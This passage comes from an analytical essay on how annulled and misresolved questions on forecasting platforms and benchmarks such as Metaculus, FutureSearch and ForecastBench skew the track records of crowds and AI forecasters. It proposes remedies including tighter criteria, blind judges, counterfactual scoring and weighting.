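| Metaculus AI questions, with six assumed annulments at 75% | 64 | 0.207 | 0.195 | 0.237 | 0.025 |
| ACX 2025, with the Starbucks question | 32 | 0.17 | 0.167 | 0.182 | 0.035 |
| OpenAI risk ratings, with persuasion | 3 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

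"Right" here means that the more likely answer happened. The published score for the risk ratings is calculated from Epoch AI's figures. The standard errors treat questions as independent, so they are too small if one burst of AI progress would settle several questions at once.

Annulment could have shifted the last two records by at most about a third of a standard error. It could have shifted the Metaculus record by slightly more than one standard error, but only if the crowd had been wrong on all six assumed questions. For records of this size, chance is usually a bigger source of uncertainty than annulment.

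One-sided annulment matters more for a platform with thousands of resolved questions than for a contest with 32, because adding questions reduces the effect of chance but not the bias from annulment. In the earlier example, a platform annuls 8% of its questions, and its forecasts on those would have scored 0.2 worse than on the rest. Its published average is therefore too good by 0.016, however many questions it has. The standard error falls to 0.016 at about 156 questions, and at around 600 the bias lies outside the usual 95% margin. On a set as large as FutureSearch's, the bias would be three times the standard error.

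FutureSearch's set has the opposite fault, since its automated resolver scored questions that should have been annulled. The expert found two of these in the sample of 100, which suggests about 30 in the full set. (The expert also found two questions where the resolver had confused Yes and No.) Scoring those 30 questions is very unlikely to have changed which model came first. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5 by 0.015, so removing them would erase the lead only if GPT-5 had scored an average of 0.75 worse than Gemini 3 Pro on them.

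Annulment can affect the result more when a contest is close. When Metaculus compared teams of bots and professionals, it scored each Yes/No question as 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the professional team's. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03 over 93 questions. To make up that deficit on the four annulled questions, the bots would have had to average about 466 points per question, for example by giving 99% to outcomes the professionals put below 1%.

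By early 2026 the bots' average against the professionals was −1.25 over 99 questions, a total deficit of about 124 points. One more question would have erased that deficit if the bots had forecast 70%, the professionals had forecast 20% and the answer had been Yes. Metaculus doesn't report how many questions it removed from the comparison. But the 95% interval, from −4.87 to 2.37, included zero, so Metaculus had already described the two teams as statistically indistinguishable.

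### Does annulment remove particular kinds of AI question?

The published data don't show whether AI questions were omitted non-randomly, because both the number of annulled questions and their likely scores are unknown for every large AI record.

Four of the annulled Yes/No questions discussed earlier have known final forecasts: the ones on Starbucks, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, disclosure laws and chatbots' reward mechanisms. If they had been resolved by intent, their scores would probably have averaged about 0.09, much better than the 0.207 on Metaculus's 64 resolved AI questions. If they had been read literally or narrowly, their scores would have averaged about 0.55. Whether these annulments helped or hurt the crowd's record therefore depends on which rule would have been used to resolve the questions. The four aren't a random sample, and their scores come from final forecasts,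 while the 0.207 is an average over each question's lifetime.

Cautious resolvers may annul more questions that should resolve No than questions that should resolve Yes. Bosse and colleagues observe that a No is hard to establish when the event is obscure. One of their example questions asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under two particular orders. The Gemini agents found no news of it and got the answer wrong. A more careful resolver with no access to the list might have annulled the question.

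If this happened often, the record would exaggerate how frequently events occur. Bosse and colleagues report that about 30% of Metaculus's Yes/No questions resolve Yes. With 8% of questions annulled, the share of Yes outcomes across all questions would be 27.6% if every annulled question should have been No, and 35.6% if every one should have been Yes. Forecasters who look well calibrated on the resolved questions could therefore be slightly overestimating how often events happen, or underestimating it by a larger amount.

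A direct test would start with a list of all the AI questions that a platform opened in a given period, including those it annulled. Reviewers who couldn't see the forecasts would use a rule chosen in advance to decide how each annulled question should have resolved. An analyst would then compare the crowd's scores on these questions with its scores on resolved questions of similar topic and length. A second comparison, between annulled and resolved questions with similar forecasts, would show whether the annulled ones produced more surprises or were just harder to predict.

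The reviewers would also need to judge some resolved questions without knowing the official answers. If they often disagreed with those answers, a difference between the two groups might come from the reviewers instead of the annulments. Repeating the exercise for another subject, such as elections, would show whether AI questions are unusual.

The main obstacle is the small number of questions. With a standard deviation of 0.2, an analyst would need about eight annulled questions for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 in the average Brier score, and about 125 for the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. At an annulment rate of 8%, a platform would have to close nearly 1,600 Yes/No questions about AI to produce 125 annulled questions. Metaculus had resolved only 64 when it published its analysis in 2023.

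## What can platforms and analysts do about annulled questions?

The best time to fix a question is before anyone has forecast on it, because later changes can damage scores. After it closes, the platform must choose between imperfect ways of resolving it, and analysts can only estimate how much that choice affected the track record.

### Preparing a question for surprises

Suppose the flight question had named one airline. Its author could have added three sentences to the criteria:

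- "A booking made by any other route, including the airline's public website, doesn't count."
- "If the airline won't say whether a booking took place, reports in two national newspapers are enough."
- "If the airline merges with another company before the deadline, the platform will annul the question."

The first sentence settles the browsing-agent dispute because "any other route" covers even products nobody has thought of yet. The drawback is that the platform must then accept a literal No even if chatbots are booking millions of flights.

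The newspapers are a fallback source, so a question can still be resolved if the main source fails. But two sources may measure different things, as the two published scores for GPT-4 did. The criteria should therefore specify when the fallback applies and which source takes priority if they conflict.

When a question lists its conditions for annulment, forecasters know what they are predicting, but a badly chosen condition can still favour one side. The merger clause roughly passes Reeves's test, but a clause annulling the question if chatbots book flights in some other way would fail it.

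Authors can also pair a narrow question, such as whether a chatbot will book a flight through an airline's plug-in, with a broad one, such as whether a chatbot will book a flight by any means, as decided by a named judge. Anna and Ben expected the same events, so both would enter about 10% on the narrow question and 80% on the broad one. Each would get Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.04, instead of one of them doing well and the other badly. Readers could also see from the two forecasts that forecasters see a 70% chance that chatbots will book flights only by some other route.

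This takes more work. Forecasters have two questions to answer, and some will skip one. The broad question also needs a judge, whose ruling may be hard to predict. Analysts can't treat the two results as independent evidence of forecasting skill, because the same events help decide both.

### When precision goes too far

A question can be easy to resolve but give readers very little information. Metaculus calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor, ambiguous question, and suggests asking for the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. The replacement is much clearer, but it measures political freedom, and the US could lose points without collapsing.

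Metaculus's writing guidelines suggest using several specific questions to cover a vague subject. For example, to find out whether the US will decline as a world power, an author could ask about its rank by GDP, the dollar's status as a reserve currency and the size of the public debt. Readers still have to decide how much each question matters.

Extra details also make Yes less likely. Suppose an AI capability is certain to arrive, but a question specifies five details about the product, each with an independent 70% chance of being right. The chance of Yes is then 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A reader who saw only the forecast might think forecasters doubted the capability would arrive.

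In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found extreme examples in a set of questions that AI had written from news reports. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a particular Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, and a sensible forecaster would have said No to almost any question like it. The researchers estimate that over 90% of the set was too specific in this way, though they call that judgment subjective.

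Long criteria also take more time to write and understand. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* thinks Metaculus's criteria have this problem, and says many questions still resolve ambiguously even though moderators review them first. A catch-all phrase such as "any other route" is a better use of a reader's time than a list of ten imagined products.

### Deciding without seeing the forecasts

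Some questions will still turn out to be flawed. The people who decide whether to annul them shouldn't know what the crowd predicted, because it could influence them even if they are trying to be fair. An administrator who sees a 95% forecast on a question about to resolve No may look harder for a fault in its wording.

A platform could give three judges the question's full text, any dated clarifications and a neutral account of what happened. Each judge would first write down how the question resolves under its literal wording, then how it resolves by the author's evident intent, and finally whether to annul it and why. This order makes judges check whether the text settles the question before they decide to annul it. Their answers also record how an annulled question would have resolved, which an analyst will need later, when the facts may be harder to find.

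The judges shouldn't read the comments either, since people often mention their forecasts there. But some comments are important evidence, such as one from February asking whether the airline's website counts. Someone else could give the judges a dated list of the arguments, without names or forecasts.

Hiding names would prevent judges from applying Reeves's rule of thumb on Manifold that a trader's demand for N/A counts against resolving the question N/A. A platform also can't completely hide the crowd's opinion, since anyone who followed AI news in 2025 could probably guess roughly what the crowd thought about a well-known product.

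If a platform annuls eight of every hundred questions, and three judges each spend half an hour on every annulled question, the work takes 12 hours per hundred questions. The judges should also review some questions that the platform intends to resolve normally. Otherwise they will know that someone thinks every question they see is broken, and they will never find faulty questions that the resolver missed. FutureSearch's automated resolver missed some. Adding eight normal questions would double the work to 24 hours. A platform with few staff may want to do this only for its main AI questions or for a random sample.

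### Three track records from one list

The platform should publish the judges' answers along with the reason for each annulment. FutureSearch attributes the annulments on Metaculus to "ambiguity or other issues", which is too vague to show whether unexpected AI progress caused any of them. More useful categories would be a capability that arrived in another form, a closed data source, a premise that no longer held, and a drafting error.

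Suppose a platform asks 20 questions about AI, resolves 17 with an average Brier score of 0.150 and annuls three. Its list of annulled questions might look like this, with the crowd's Brier score in brackets after each answer.

| Annulled question | Forecast | Reason | Strict resolution | Resolution by intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight booking through a plug-in | 30% | Capability in another form | No (0.09) | Yes (0.49) |
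| 90% on Benchmark B | 80% | Closed data source | No (0.64) | Yes (0.04) |
| A new team's first AI model | 60% | Vanished premise | No (0.36) | Undecided (0.16 or 0.36) |

The judges couldn't agree on what the third question's author would have wanted, so the analyst enters both possible scores. The list contains three track records.

| Treatment of the three questions | Questions | Average Brier score |
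|---|---|---|
| Left out | 17 | 0.150 |
| Strict resolution | 20 | 0.182 |
| Resolution by intent | 20 | 0.162 to 0.172 |

In this example, leaving the questions out made the crowd look better whichever rule is used. But most of the gap under strict resolution comes from Benchmark B. A reader who thinks it unfair to resolve a question No because a leaderboard closed can drop that question and get 0.158. Readers can make this adjustment only if the platform publishes the individual entries as well as the averages.

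Analysts should score only the forecasts made before the question broke. After that, forecasters who expect an annulment may raise their forecasts to 99.9%, and scoring those as predictions of a plug-in would make the crowd look badly overconfident.

### Does this bring the unfairness back?

One objection is that scoring people on a counterfactual resolution removes the protection annulment was meant to give them. If the criteria had said "official booking service", a strict answer of No would again make Ben look like a poor forecaster.

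These scores don't have to affect individual forecasters. The platform can keep basing prizes and rankings on resolved questions alone and use the counterfactual answers only for the crowd's combined record, so forecasters have the same incentives as before. This fully protects Ben's prize money, but it protects his reputation only if the platform doesn't publish his individual forecasts. Otherwise, anyone could calculate the missing score.

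Keeping the records separate also protects the main one from doubtful answers. Paleka and colleagues show what happens under a logarithmic score if some resolutions are wrong at random. In their model, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a share *η* of the answers is wrong, a forecaster who knows every true probability scores best by never going below

2*η* / (1 + 2*η*)

or above 1 minus that amount. With 2% of answers wrong, the limits are 3.8% and 96.2%. The benefit is tiny, but forecasters would still have a reason to report something other than their true beliefs. A platform that forced every broken question into a Yes or No could create this problem for everyone.

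Forecasters may have expected the annulment, which is a harder problem. In one version of the flight example, the best forecast was 50% under annulment, 40% under strict resolution and 60% under resolution by intent. A crowd that forecast perfectly under annulment would score 0.01 worse on average under either of the other rules. For the capability that would probably arrive in another form, the best forecast under annulment was 33%, and a crowd that gave it would score 0.08 worse on average under strict resolution and 0.32 worse under resolution by intent. A large gap between the three records shows that annulment matters, but it may not mean that anyone forecast badly.

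### Weighting the questions that survive

When a platform hasn't recorded counterfactual answers, an analyst can report how many questions it annulled and give the best and worst possible scores. The analyst can also give more weight to resolved questions of the kinds that often get annulled. If a question had an estimated 75% chance of being resolved, its score is multiplied by 1/0.75, or about 1.33. Each group of questions then has the influence it would have had without annulments.

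Suppose a platform asks 100 questions that last three months and 100 that last a year.

| Length | Asked | Kept | Average Brier score | Weight per kept question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 100 | 95 | 0.12 | 1.05 |
| One year | 100 | 75 | 0.17 | 1.33 |

The ordinary average over the 170 kept questions is 0.142, and the weighted average is 0.145. If annulment depended only on a question's length, 0.145 would be the better estimate of the average for all 200. An analyst could also base the weights on other features, such as the topic, the type of data source and the forecast itself. Wang and Pfeiffer's decision markets use similar weights, but the decision-maker in those markets knows the exact chance of selection. An analyst of annulled questions has to estimate the chance that a question is kept. Errors in that estimate matter most when the chance is small, because one lucky forecast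 can then get enough weight to change the average substantially.

Weighting fails when annulment depends on how the question would have resolved. Suppose the crowd forecast 30% on all the year-long questions, and 15 of the 75 kept resolved Yes. The platform annulled the other 25 because each capability had arrived in a form the question didn't describe. Under strict resolution, those 25 would resolve No and score 0.09 each. Judged by the questions' intent, they would resolve Yes and score 0.49 each. If the five missing short questions would have scored like the other short ones, the average over all 200 is 0.135 under strict resolution and 0.185 by intent.

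The weighted figure of 0.145 matches neither. It is further from the strict answer than the ordinary average was, because weighting uses the 75 kept questions to represent the 25 missing ones. But questions were always annulled when the capability arrived in another form, so none of the 75 can represent that outcome. Adding more details about topics or data sources wouldn't fix this. Without the judges' counterfactual answers, the analyst has to give a range.

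### What forecasting benchmarks disclose

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a public test of how well AI systems forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the test and releases new sets of 1,000 questions every two weeks. Some questions come from data series such as share prices and temperatures. Others, called "market questions" in the paper, come from forecasting platforms including Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket.

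ForecastBench uses an AI model to remove low-quality questions before choosing each question set. Karger and colleagues report that this reduced Manifold's questions from 405 to 372 and left Metaculus's 722 unchanged. Because the filter runs before anyone forecasts, the answers can't influence which questions it removes. The filter can still make a test easier or harder, but everyone gets the same questions.

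It is unclear how ForecastBench scores a market question that is annulled later. Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores each forecast against the platform's latest crowd forecast, and afterwards it uses the platform's official answer. If Metaculus annuls the question, there is no official answer to use. The format for published resolutions has fields for the result and for whether the question has resolved, but none for a reason. It is also unclear how the institute's expert panel on AI and its forecasting tournaments treat broken questions.

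The published totals don't show how many questions were annulled either. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's scores, counts 90 market questions in the set that the benchmark gave to human forecasters in July 2024. Karger and colleagues' comparison of humans and AI uses 76. By August 2026, 57 of the 90 had resolved. Many of the other 33 may simply have distant deadlines, since one ForecastBench question about banana exports runs until the end of 2034. A column showing which questions were open, annulled or missing for another reason would make this clear and take almost no work to add.

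ForecastBench is otherwise unusually open. The institute publishes its code, the forecasts and daily files of question difficulty, which allowed Dominus to recalculate the scores. Dominus found that the published index for the superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, fell by 4.7 points in four months although their forecasts hadn't changed. The benchmark had rescaled its scores as the pool of market questions became harder. The institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would be a convenient time to start recording annulments and the reasons for them.

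A benchmark could avoid most disputes by using only questions about data series, which rarely need interpretation. But Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* argues that AI has an advantage on these questions because there is plenty of past data, and that some of ForecastBench's market questions are more like the ones Good Judgment's clients ask. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this argument. Still, a benchmark that avoided every question that might be annulled would barely test the ability to forecast unfamiliar developments in AI.

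Metaculus discloses annulments more directly in its tournaments for AI bots. In a report on the first quarter of 2025, Wilson and Bash of Metaculus compared bots with professionals on "only the 96 non-annulled questions". The professionals had 100 questions, so readers can see that four were left out. But the report lists 48 Yes/No, 24 multiple-choice and 20 numerical questions, a total of 92, which leaves four more unaccounted for. Wilson and Bash chose their method for selecting the bot team before they knew the results. Metaculus could also set its annulment rules before it knows the results, so that nobody could suspect it of choosing them to help one side.

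### Filters that researchers add

Researchers who test AI on old questions often download only those that resolved, which leaves out the ones the platform annulled, and then apply their own filters. Paleka and colleagues show how selecting only resolved questions can give away answers. If a test in 2025 includes the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", an AI system can work out that the answer must be No, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a Yes couldn't have been known yet. The same reasoning gives Yes for questions that resolved long before their deadlines, like the ones Lehmann studied. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set and 10% in another had resolved early.

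Their remedy, much like Lehmann's, is to use a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the test. This would also exclude questions that can resolve Yes but never No, including any that a platform failed to annul. But it would leave fewer questions, and they are already scarce for testing new AI models, because researchers need events that happened after the model's training data ended.

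Some filters also remove good questions. Researchers often drop questions with few forecasters because Manifold has many personal ones, such as "Will I lift weights today?" In the months Paleka and colleagues examined, more than half of Manifold's resolved questions had fewer than 12 forecasters. Many of these were reasonable questions that had attracted few forecasters, and the filter was especially likely to remove questions that resolved quickly. A researcher who reports only the final number of questions hides both this filtering and the platform's annulments.

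Paleka and colleagues don't claim to have proved that these flaws made AI forecasters look better than they are. Rankings might stay the same if every system benefited equally. But one system may exploit the clues in a question set more than another, so researchers should publish the number of questions left after each filter and keep the excluded questions available for others to score.
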